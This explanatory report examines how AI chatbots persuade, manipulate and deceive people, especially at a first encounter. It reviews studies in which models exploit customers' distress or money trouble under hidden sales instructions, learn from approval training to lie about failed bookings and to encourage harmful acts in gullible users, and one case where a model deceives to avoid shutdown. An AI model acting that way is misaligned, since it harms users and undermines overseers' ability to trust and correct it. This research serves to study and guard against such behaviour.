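# Persuasion and manipulation when people first talk to a highly capable AI system

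## What persuasion, manipulation and a first encounter mean

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied it in speakers, advertisers and governments. Researchers have recently begun to study it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose a fresh reply to each message and can discuss almost any subject. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Much of these systems' influence is harmless or useful. The harder case is a person who talks to a highly capable system for the first time, with no record of its honesty to go by and perhaps no way to check its arguments.

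### One question, four answers

Suppose a woman with £5,000 asks a chatbot whether to buy a savings bond that pays 4.5% a year and locks the money away for five years. Her existing account pays 3.5% and lets her withdraw whenever she likes. She mentions that her roof may need repairs next spring.

The chatbot could reply that the bond would earn her about £50 more in the first year, that she could not use the money for the roof, and that the bank's published terms confirm both points. This is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the definition that the AI company Google DeepMind uses, in which a rationally persuasive output supplies "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence".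 *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny.

Or the chatbot could write that most people her age have left saving too late, that she surely does not want her children to have to support her, and that the offer may be gone tomorrow. Even if all of that is true, it is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear, guilt or a cognitive bias (a predictable error of judgement). El-Sayed and colleagues use the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason by working outside a person's awareness and influence that counters it by stirring a feeling that the person notices but that pulls against their better judgement. The remark about her children counters reason.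 The warning about the offer may work without her noticing, because people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

A third reply falsely assures her that she can take the money out at any time. This lie is a clear case of deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief. A fourth praises the higher rate and leaves out the five-year lock. It contains no false sentence, but it also deceives her because she comes away believing something false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, as both DeepMind papers do. Manipulation does not require deception, since the appeal to guilt can work without causing any false belief.

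All four replies count as persuasion in the broad sense. Some authors reserve the word for rational persuasion and others extend it to threats; El-Sayed and colleagues take a position in between. Their definition excludes coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudges, which rearrange the choice itself, as when a bank's website ticks the box for the bond in advance. Persuasion also need not be intentional. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leaves out intent because a system may convince people of things that its designers never meant it to.

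### Where researchers disagree about the line

Few real conversations are as clear-cut as these examples. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming the client about his body. Appeals to emotion are not necessarily manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point to graphic pictures of the harm smoking does, which give the viewer no new information but do not clearly manipulate anyone. One test is whether the feeling fits the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists, among other tactics, inducing an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. For example, it is appropriate to feel some worry about a leaking roof, but not to panic about an offer that will be back next week.

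Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Much of the dispute is about whether manipulation must be covert. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that it often is, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite Klenk, who argues that some manipulation is not. The woman who feels the guilt, sees exactly what the chatbot is doing and buys the bond anyway seems to be an example. DeepMind's 2024 definition can cover her case because it requires exploiting biases or misrepresenting information in ways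 likely to degrade a person's decision-making, and does not mention secrecy.

Definitions of manipulation that rely on intent are harder to apply to machines than to people. The philosopher Robert Noggle's account, which Werner (2024) discusses in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, defines a manipulative act by what the influencer intends, but there is no agreed method for determining what a language model intends. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect. Akbulut and colleagues build on that definition but write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which seems to reintroduce intent. Their measurements don't depend on intent, though, because they count manipulative cues in the model's output.

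Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it fails to respect the target's ability to deliberate. Whether it also does harm in its outcome depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for the person. If the chatbot frightens the woman into a bond that happens to suit her, she has suffered only the harm of the process. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), refers to tricking people "into making harmful choices", which is closer to the Act than to the paper it summarises. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing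 that the child is allergic to it.

A definition by process is the most useful of these to the person in the conversation, because she cannot see the system's intentions and the outcome lies in the future. But the process can mislead her too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers a persuader who offers false reasons, and doubts that this counts as rational persuasion. On the screen, false reasons would look the same as true ones, with figures, steps and a conclusion, so she would have to check the facts herself to tell whether she had received an argument or a deception.

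### Three kinds of first encounter

A first encounter is a person's first conversations with an AI system whose abilities and honesty they have had no chance to assess. People ordinarily check speakers and their claims before accepting them, a habit that psychologists call epistemic vigilance. To do this, they need the speaker's track record, some idea of what the speaker wants, and a way to test what the speaker says. Which of these they lack varies from person to person.

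A newcomer to chatbots lacks nearly all of this knowledge. There are still many newcomers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The newcomer may not know that a model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, or that the company behind the website could earn a commission on the bond. Her one advantage is that her questions are often ordinary enough to check elsewhere. A call to the bank would settle the point about withdrawals, if she thought to ask.

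An experienced user who meets a much more capable model has experience only with a different system. Years of use may have taught him to look for clumsy arithmetic and invented references. If the new model no longer makes those mistakes, he may feel reassured, although their absence is little evidence that the model is honest. He probably knows who runs the service and how it makes money, but he loses the ability to check the model's arguments because they can now go beyond his own competence. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, put even specialists in this position on some subjects.

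A developer's staff who try out a model before its release know far more. They can see the instructions it received, they know roughly how it was trained, and they can ask it the same question a thousand times. But no one yet has a record of how it behaves with the public, and its behavior in testing may not carry over, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Staff can also know how a system was trained without knowing its aims. Working for the developer does not make a person immune to persuasion, either. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, which *Artificial Influence* treats as persuasion that Google never intended. We cannot tell from one case how often this happens.

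In each of these encounters, the sensible aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is on the topic in question. Both refusing to believe anything a system writes and believing all of it would miss that aim.

### Where the risk comes from

The same bad advice about the bond could have three quite different origins.

A model may persuade or manipulate users because its operator told it to. The operator is the company or person who puts a model in front of users and writes its standing instructions, which users normally do not see. A bank could instruct a model to sell the bond, and a fraudster could instruct one to extract the £5,000. Bengio and colleagues note that many companies have begun placing sponsored content in chatbot conversations or using AI sales agents.

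Training can produce the advice without anyone asking for it. Developers commonly refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model towards answers that would score well. Carroll and colleagues use a causal diagram to describe the resulting incentive: a system has an incentive to influence something when a path runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. Here the path runs from the answer, through the reader's feelings, to the rating, and the bond's merits need not affect the rating. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If the woman already sounds keen on the bond, the model tells her it is a shrewd choice. Sycophancy pushes people further towards what they already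 think, whereas an operator selling a product wants to move everyone towards that product. The incentive doesn't guarantee sycophancy, since training may fail to find the behaviour that it would have rewarded.

Finally, the system may persuade people in order to achieve an aim that neither its operator nor its developer chose. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a system's propensity to act against human intentions or values. A system with some long-term aim might steer the woman towards whatever product kept her dependent on its advice. In more serious scenarios, Bengio and colleagues write, manipulation could help a system evade oversight. They reproduce an exchange in which researchers told the model Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it faced shutdown and replacement. The model claimed to be its own replacement. Because the researchers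 had supplied the goal, the exchange illustrates how a model might deceive to achieve an aim, but not how it would acquire one unprompted. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, though they admit that there is no consensus on how to establish this.

A user cannot tell from the text of one answer which of these origins applies. More than one can apply at once, for instance when a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking and then sells advertising in it.

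### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so researchers compare groups. They ask participants to rate their attitude on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly assign some of them to talk to the AI system, and ask everyone again afterwards. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. With enough people, those differences are small, so a larger difference at the end can be attributed to what the participants did in between.

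The control group is the people who do not talk to the system. In some experiments they do nothing. In others, an active control group does something comparable, such as reading about the same subject, to account for the effect of spending ten minutes thinking about it. The choice of control changes what the result means. In DeepMind's experiments, the control group read information cards slanted towards one option, so the result measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. The difference might well have been larger if the control group had read nothing.

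In an invented experiment, 100 people in each group are asked how good an idea it would be to buy the savings bond.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks to the chatbot | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| Reads a neutral leaflet | 40 | 44 | +4 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, 14 − 4 = 10 percentage points. Reporting only the 14 would credit the chatbot with 4 points that a leaflet could have produced. To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points here, the effect is 10 / 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. Chance also affects the estimate. Comparing the final scores of groups this small gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points. With 1,000 people in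 each group, it would narrow to about 8 to 12.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were. The second pattern would be far more worrying for the people who moved. In neither case did 10% of people change their minds. A shift on a scale also doesn't show whether someone will act, for example by buying something, so Akbulut and colleagues add tasks in which participants commit to an action or put money behind their choice.

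The figure also doesn't distinguish fair means from unfair ones. A chatbot could score 10 points by giving only accurate reasons or by lying. Studies of manipulation therefore need to measure both efficacy, which is how far an attempt at manipulation changes beliefs or behaviour, and propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because a participant who changed her mind may have responded to the honest parts of the conversation. Comparing results across studies also requires care, because percentage points can measure different things. In Bengio and colleagues' table of experiments, they measure a rise in people's errors in one row and a shift in people's stated beliefs in another.

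## How a capable system could exploit psychological weaknesses

The woman asking about interest rates for her £5,000 is habitually polite, short of time and worried about her roof, and the way she writes may reveal something of her character. A system could exploit any of these. The four routes differ in how much the system has to know about her and in whether one conversation would be enough. Researchers have demonstrated some of the steps with people and others only with simulated users, while the rest are guesses about more capable systems.

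### Social responses to anything that converses

People apply human social rules to machines, even when they know what they are dealing with. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) named this idea in *Computers Are Social Actors*. In their best-known experiment, people completed a lesson on a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, as though they were being polite to it.

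Even very weak AI systems can give users an illusion of personhood. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned users' statements back into questions, yet some people confided in it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time when GPT-3 was a leading model, cites ELIZA and the companion app Replika as evidence of this illusion.

A system using this approach would write "I", thank the woman for her patience and sympathise about the roof before recommending the bond, so that turning it down felt slightly rude. It would not need to know anything about her. A single session is enough to make people polite to a computer, but that politeness only means changing a rating by a few points, and handing over one's savings would be a much bigger step.

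The response may also fade with familiarity. In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment and found no sign of the effect. She suggested that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new. If that is right, the response should be strongest at a first encounter, though her experiment did not involve chatbots.

### Shortcuts when there is too much to weigh

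The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes to persuasion. They differ in elaboration, which means how much people think through the content of a message. People who are willing and able to think it through take the central route and judge the message by how strong its arguments seem. People who lack the motivation, time or knowledge take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's air of expertise or the number of arguments. Most listening falls somewhere between the two.

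Petty and Cacioppo (1984) tested how the number and quality of arguments affect persuasion in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. Students read a proposal for a compulsory final examination, with either three or nine arguments for it, all strong or all weak. Some believed that the exam might soon apply to them, and others that it was ten years away. When the exam was ten years away, nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, even if the arguments were weak. When it might soon apply to them, students paid attention to the arguments' quality, and extra weak arguments did not help.

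In seconds, a language model can give a woman nine fluent reasons to buy a bond, and nine more if she objects. Experiments with chatbots measure this as claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. The system would need to know only that she was too tired, hurried or out of her depth to weigh the reasons, and a few long technical answers could put her in that state. One conversation can shift an opinion this way, although Petty and Cacioppo hold that attitudes formed from cues, such as the number of arguments, fade sooner and guide behaviour less than attitudes formed by weighing the arguments.

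Thinking harder about an argument is only a partial defence against manipulation. Researchers who use the elaboration likelihood model usually sort arguments into strong and weak by asking other people how convincing they are, so a "strong" argument need not be true. Someone who cannot check an argument's figures could think it through carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

A capable system could exploit cognitive biases in a similar way. As Deceptive Design's *Chapter 6* points out, people fall into them fairly predictably, so whoever writes the message can plan for them without knowing the reader.

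### Approval, company and relief

Someone who is lonely, anxious or unsure of themselves may want company or reassurance from a conversation as well as information. A system could praise their judgement, so that disagreeing with it would mean giving up the compliment. *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people felt better about their work and about a computer when it praised them, even if they knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. The system could also do the person a favour, such as drafting a letter to their roofer, and rely on their feeling that they owe something in return.

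The system could also start by asking the user for a small commitment, such as whether she agrees that saving matters, and then ask for larger ones. *Compliance Without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) tested this tactic on Californian householders. Fewer than one in five agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawn when asked with no earlier request, but about three-quarters agreed if they had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later experiments generally found smaller effects.

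To exploit these weaknesses, the system must know what the person needs, and people often volunteer it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with such a disclosure. The study gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. It first recorded which option each model recommended by default, then gave the model instructions, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the other one. Fourteen of the 15 complied to some degree.

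Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". This design separates ordinary selling from exploiting a weakness. With the hidden goal, the nine open-source models used customers' situations to persuade them more often. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and 6.7 points larger for distressed customers than for calm ones.

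The models also matched their tactics to each customer's weakness. They mostly responded to distress by promising relief, and to money trouble by describing the cost as a saving or an investment. With customers who had nobody to talk to, their most common tactic was to offer themselves as someone to rely on, although they did not exploit these customers more often than those with friends and family. Customers who admitted to knowing little were not targeted more often either. The open-source models exploited that admission slightly less often than a customer's claim to be well informed, which is mildly reassuring for newcomers.

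All of this concerns single replies to invented customers, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have followed the advice. One reply may be enough to pressure someone to buy something, but dependence should take longer to develop. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the imagined AI companion needs some months to become as influential as a charismatic partner.

### Tailoring to traits the person never mentions

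If a customer writes that money is tight, the system can use that fact without having to infer it. Fuller tailoring means inferring a trait the person has not mentioned, such as anxiety or a liking for novelty, and choosing arguments to suit it.

This route requires the most information about the person. Park and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, predicted Facebook users' personality traits from their posts. The predictions correlated at roughly 0.4 with the users' own questionnaire answers, which is strong enough to help sort thousands of people into groups but too weak to describe any one of them reliably. Each user had also written at least 1,000 words, whereas the woman's question about the bond might be 50 words long. A long conversation, or a service that remembered earlier ones, would supply more text. A capable system might also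 learn faster by asking questions and adjusting to the answers, but that is extrapolation. Even a correct inference helps only if a tailored message persuades better than a good general one, and the experiments that Jiang and colleagues cite have produced conflicting results on this.

Some evidence suggests that a system can steer people towards harmful choices without being given manipulation strategies. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed a purchase or an emotional problem with an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral, some had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, and some had that aim plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden aim alone, 41.5% with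 the strategies added, and 12.8% with a neutral adviser.

The adviser with the strategies adapted them, using more guilt and appeals to pleasure in emotional scenarios and more urgency in financial ones, but gained little or nothing by doing so. People with lower self-esteem made somewhat worse financial choices, but the association was weak, and Sabour and colleagues had screened out those most at risk. The four routes are therefore a guide to people's weaknesses, but a system may be able to find out what works without a list of them.

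### Learning weaknesses from behaviour

A program can find such weaknesses by itself, using only a record of people's choices. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) demonstrated this in three steps.

1. They collected the choices that people made in a simple task under ordinary conditions and fitted a model to them. The model was a recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running summary of events so far. It learned to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
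2. They trained a second program, the adversary, against this model. The adversary controlled what the model received and earned points whenever the model behaved as the researchers wanted. Training ran to hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than live participants could have sat through.
3. They tested the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks the model of human choice ran alongside, updating its summary of each person after every move so that the adversary could respond to that individual.

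In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 smiles to each square, so neither was better overall. People still chose the square the adversary was promoting 70% of the time, because of how it timed the smiles. In simulations, the adversary rewarded its own square until the person had settled on it, then assigned the other square's smiles to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

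| Task | People whose choices trained the model | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the promoted square; an even split would be 50% |
| Pressing a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the shapes came in random order |
| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

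The investment task is the one most like a relationship. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The investment tripled in value, and the adversary, playing the partner, chose how much to return. The adversary repaid generously at first, cut repayments once the person was investing freely, and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to even out the two players' earnings, which also worked, so the method is not harmful in itself.

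These experiments differ greatly from a conversation about savings. The adversary controlled every consequence that people saw and had a complete record of what they did. People could make at most five kinds of move, had no opinions about squares to defend, and had only cents at stake. In a conversation, the possible replies are endless, and the person may make the decision that matters days later at the bank, where the system cannot observe it. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that the model predicts poorly in situations unlike those it learned from, and in the squares task the adversary did better against the model, at 76.4%, than against people.

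The result does apply to first encounters in one respect, because the adversary had no history with any of these 157 people. It started from a model of how other people choose and adjusted to each new person as they played. Its strategy was also specific to humans, since an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm scored only 58.1% when tested on the model of human choice.

### How training on approval can produce manipulation

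Dezfouli and colleagues set out to build an adversary, but a developer could also create one by accident through the path in Carroll and colleagues' diagram, where a system's answer affects how the user feels and that feeling affects the user's rating. *Risks from AI persuasion* anticipated this, warning that systems trained on naive customer feedback would tend to tell people what they want to hear.

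Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. They treat training as reweighting the answers a model might already give. The reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

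Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model endorses it in 20% of its answers. Suppose also that raters prefer the endorsing answer in 73% of comparisons, which under the usual scoring model gives it a reward one point higher than a correction. With β = 1, the share of endorsing answers becomes

0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 0.40.

With β = 2, endorsement reaches 65%, even though nobody asked for flattery. If raters preferred corrections, the same calculation would push endorsement down, and if the model never endorsed the belief, training would have nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, stresses that the direction of the shift depends on bias in the comparison data, so preference training need not make a model more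 sycophantic.

Training a model to win users' approval can produce worse behaviour than agreement. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, safety-tuned model to win thumbs-up ratings. Other language models gave the ratings, playing users who talked about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the simulated users marked the model down for mentioning errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy conversations, users who wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal rewarded the model for giving it, and the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

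Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. Background descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving proper advice to nearly everyone else. Harmful encouragement lowered ratings from the majority and raised them from the minority, so the model could score highest by telling the two groups apart. It also learned to do this using differences other than gullibility. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before. Removing training conversations that another model judged harmful had mixed results. The booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

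These results are two years old, and they rest on two assumptions: that some real people reward harmful answers, and that developers would train on those rewards without correcting for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, partly supports the first assumption. It found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices, but less often than usual to some where the harm had already happened.

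In a live test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on the heart reactions that people left on the Meta AI chatbot's replies, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They describe the results in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They tested each version of the model on at least a million prompts from the public. The version that gave hearts the most weight in training received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. It also became more effusive, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye at odd moments, apparently because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

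Training on real people's approval did teach a model to exploit that signal, though in a way more silly than harmful. Han and colleagues measured tone, helpfulness and safety, but did not test whether the model treated susceptible users differently, so the 2% finding has still been shown only with simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also found deception, again in a simulation. When models competed for the approval of simulated audiences, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful. For released products, Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account, in which the company blames a change for the worse on training that gave too much weight to short-term user reactions.

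### What greater capability would add

Williams and colleagues, and El and Zou, in effect carried out two of the three steps in the choice experiments by using a stand-in for people and training a model against it. Neither team tested the result on the public, which Williams and colleagues say would have been costly and ethically fraught. Their stand-in was also cruder in one respect, because the simulated users in the therapy conversations were language models following a prompt, whereas the model of human choice had learned from hundreds of real participants. A large AI company could in principle build a better stand-in from its records of vast numbers of real conversations. The largest extrapolation in the argument is how well an adversary trained on that stand-in would work on people.

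*Risks from AI persuasion* gives a reason to doubt that a system could exploit psychological weaknesses quickly. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's behaviour in a short exchange. The essay treats sustained contact and trust as more important. A system would not have to convince people permanently if they kept returning to it before the effect wore off. The adversary in the investment task did something similar over ten rounds, repaying generously before it began to take. It is still conjecture that a chatbot could learn to do this over weeks of conversation. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, the process was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training over one or two.

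A more capable model does not necessarily exploit people more. Under an open instruction to sell, the newest Gemini model that Jiang and colleagues tested showed a targeting effect of 19.4 percentage points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble. Under the same instruction and several stronger ones, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in no more than 2.1% of its replies. This suggests that developers can train a capable model not to exploit a customer's troubles, even when the company deploying it tells it to sell.

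## Why a listener may reasonably distrust a system that argues better than they can

A customer cannot tell whether the model behind a chat window resembles GPT-6.1-sol or the models that exploited people's money troubles. The woman deciding about the savings bond can only read the chatbot's case for it and notice whether she is convinced. Normally, being convinced would be some evidence that the bond was good, because it is harder to make a good case for a bad product. But if a speaker could make any claim convincing, being convinced would be no evidence that the claim was true.

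### How far a convincing argument should move her

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this argument precise. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The listener multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

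Suppose the claim is that she can withdraw her money early without a penalty. The evidence is that the chatbot argued for this and she found the argument convincing. Let s be the chance that the system argues only for what is true. Otherwise, it argues for the claim regardless, and equally convincingly. If the claim is true, she will hear a convincing argument from either sort of system. If it is false, she will hear one only from the unscrupulous sort, which has a chance of 1 − s. The likelihood ratio is therefore

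1 / (1 − s).

If she starts at 50%, her odds are 1 to 1. With s = 0.9 they rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

| Chance that the system argues only for what is true (s) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after starting at 50% | Belief after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 92% |

The formula leaves out the quality of the argument because, if both sorts of system argue equally well, a better argument gives her no extra reason to believe the claim. Her confidence depends on s, which covers the system's knowledge as well as its honesty, since a sincere but mistaken system also argues for false claims. At a first encounter she has little basis for estimating s, and guessing 0.9 instead of 0.5 raises her confidence in the claim from 67% to 91%.

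When s is 0, her belief stays at 50%, and she has reason to ignore the argument. She would have reason to believe the opposite only if the system were more likely to argue for false claims than true ones. For example, if a commission led it to argue for every false claim but only half of the true ones, hearing its argument should lower her belief from 50% to 33%.

### When truth is easier to argue for, or to check

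The calculation assumes that the unscrupulous system argues equally well for true and false claims. Suppose instead that any system has a 90% chance of convincing her of a true claim, but an unscrupulous one has only a 60% chance of convincing her of a false one. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.9 / (0.6 × (1 − s)). Even if s = 0, the ratio is 1.5, which raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%. Experiments can test whether true claims have such an advantage. If they do, the advantage could shrink as systems improve, because both chances could approach 100%.

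The calculation also assumes that she cannot check anything. If a call to the bank would expose a false claim four times out of five, a claim that passed this check would have a likelihood ratio of at least 5, and her belief would rise to 83% or more. This helps only with the claims she checks. A system that could predict which claims she would check could be accurate about those and lie about the rest, and each successful check would then make her trust it more than she should.

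Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that a logical proof is believable even from an untrustworthy source. They discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's example of a speaker who lays out a logical argument and expects the listener to be persuaded by the premises, not by trust in the speaker. The woman can confirm the bond's extra £50 a year with a calculator, but she cannot calculate whether the bond allows early withdrawals. The Bayesian argument applies to premises like the second, which she has to take on trust.

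### Goldman's five cues

People face a milder version of this problem whenever they consult an expert. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts and a novice who hears both sides, whereas someone talking to a chatbot often hears only one.

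Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot verify it. He presumes that such statements make up much of an expert's argument, so she can rarely judge the argument directly. She may still be able to judge how experts perform in a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. A language model answers quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, and training it on people's ratings creates something like a market for demeanour. Even if a system won every exchange with a human expert, that would show that it was knowledgeable but not that it was honest.

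Credentials have a similar limitation. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that a newcomer has mastered their methods and knows the basic facts. The nearest equivalent for a new model is its scores on exams and benchmarks. A high score suggests that the system can find the right answer about the bond, but not that it will share it when its operator wants to sell. Tests of honesty would be more relevant, though their value is limited if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

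A source's interests are often easier for a novice to find out than most other things about it. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The woman can find out which company runs the chatbot and perhaps how it makes money, but she cannot see the operator's instructions or any aim the system acquired in training. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for an outsider to detect. If rival developers all train their models on users' approval, comparing their products will not reveal a shared tendency to give agreeable answers.

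Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice can use them because anyone can eventually check some claims that only experts can assess at first. For example, ordinary people cannot now verify a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day could look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not, and so must a mechanic whose repairs work.

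A new system has no track record with the listener at a first encounter. Other people's experience can help if the company has not changed the model since. But a good record can also mislead. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes imagines an assistant that is reliably right about daily matters where its user knows the truth. The user comes to trust it more than friends on questions the user cannot check, and lets it filter their news. This trust would be sensible if the assistant were honest, but a dishonest one could build the same record by telling the truth for as long as that served its purpose. A record is most informative about situations like those in which the speaker earned it. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a reliable guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

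### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Agreement from others seems easy to get. The woman could ask the chatbot again in a new window, or have her brother ask it on his phone. If all three conversations gave the same answer, they might feel like a consensus.

Goldman explains what is wrong with this by describing a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from a second person Y adds to the evidence from a first person X only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false:

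P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false).

A blind follower agrees with a guru's claim whether it is true or false, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence for it. Goldman notes that the follower need not always agree. Someone who echoes the guru 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, also adds no evidence.

Suppose an adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%. A second endorsement from an equally accurate and fully independent adviser would raise it to 94%. Endorsements from advisers who only repeat the first would leave it at 80%, however many there were.

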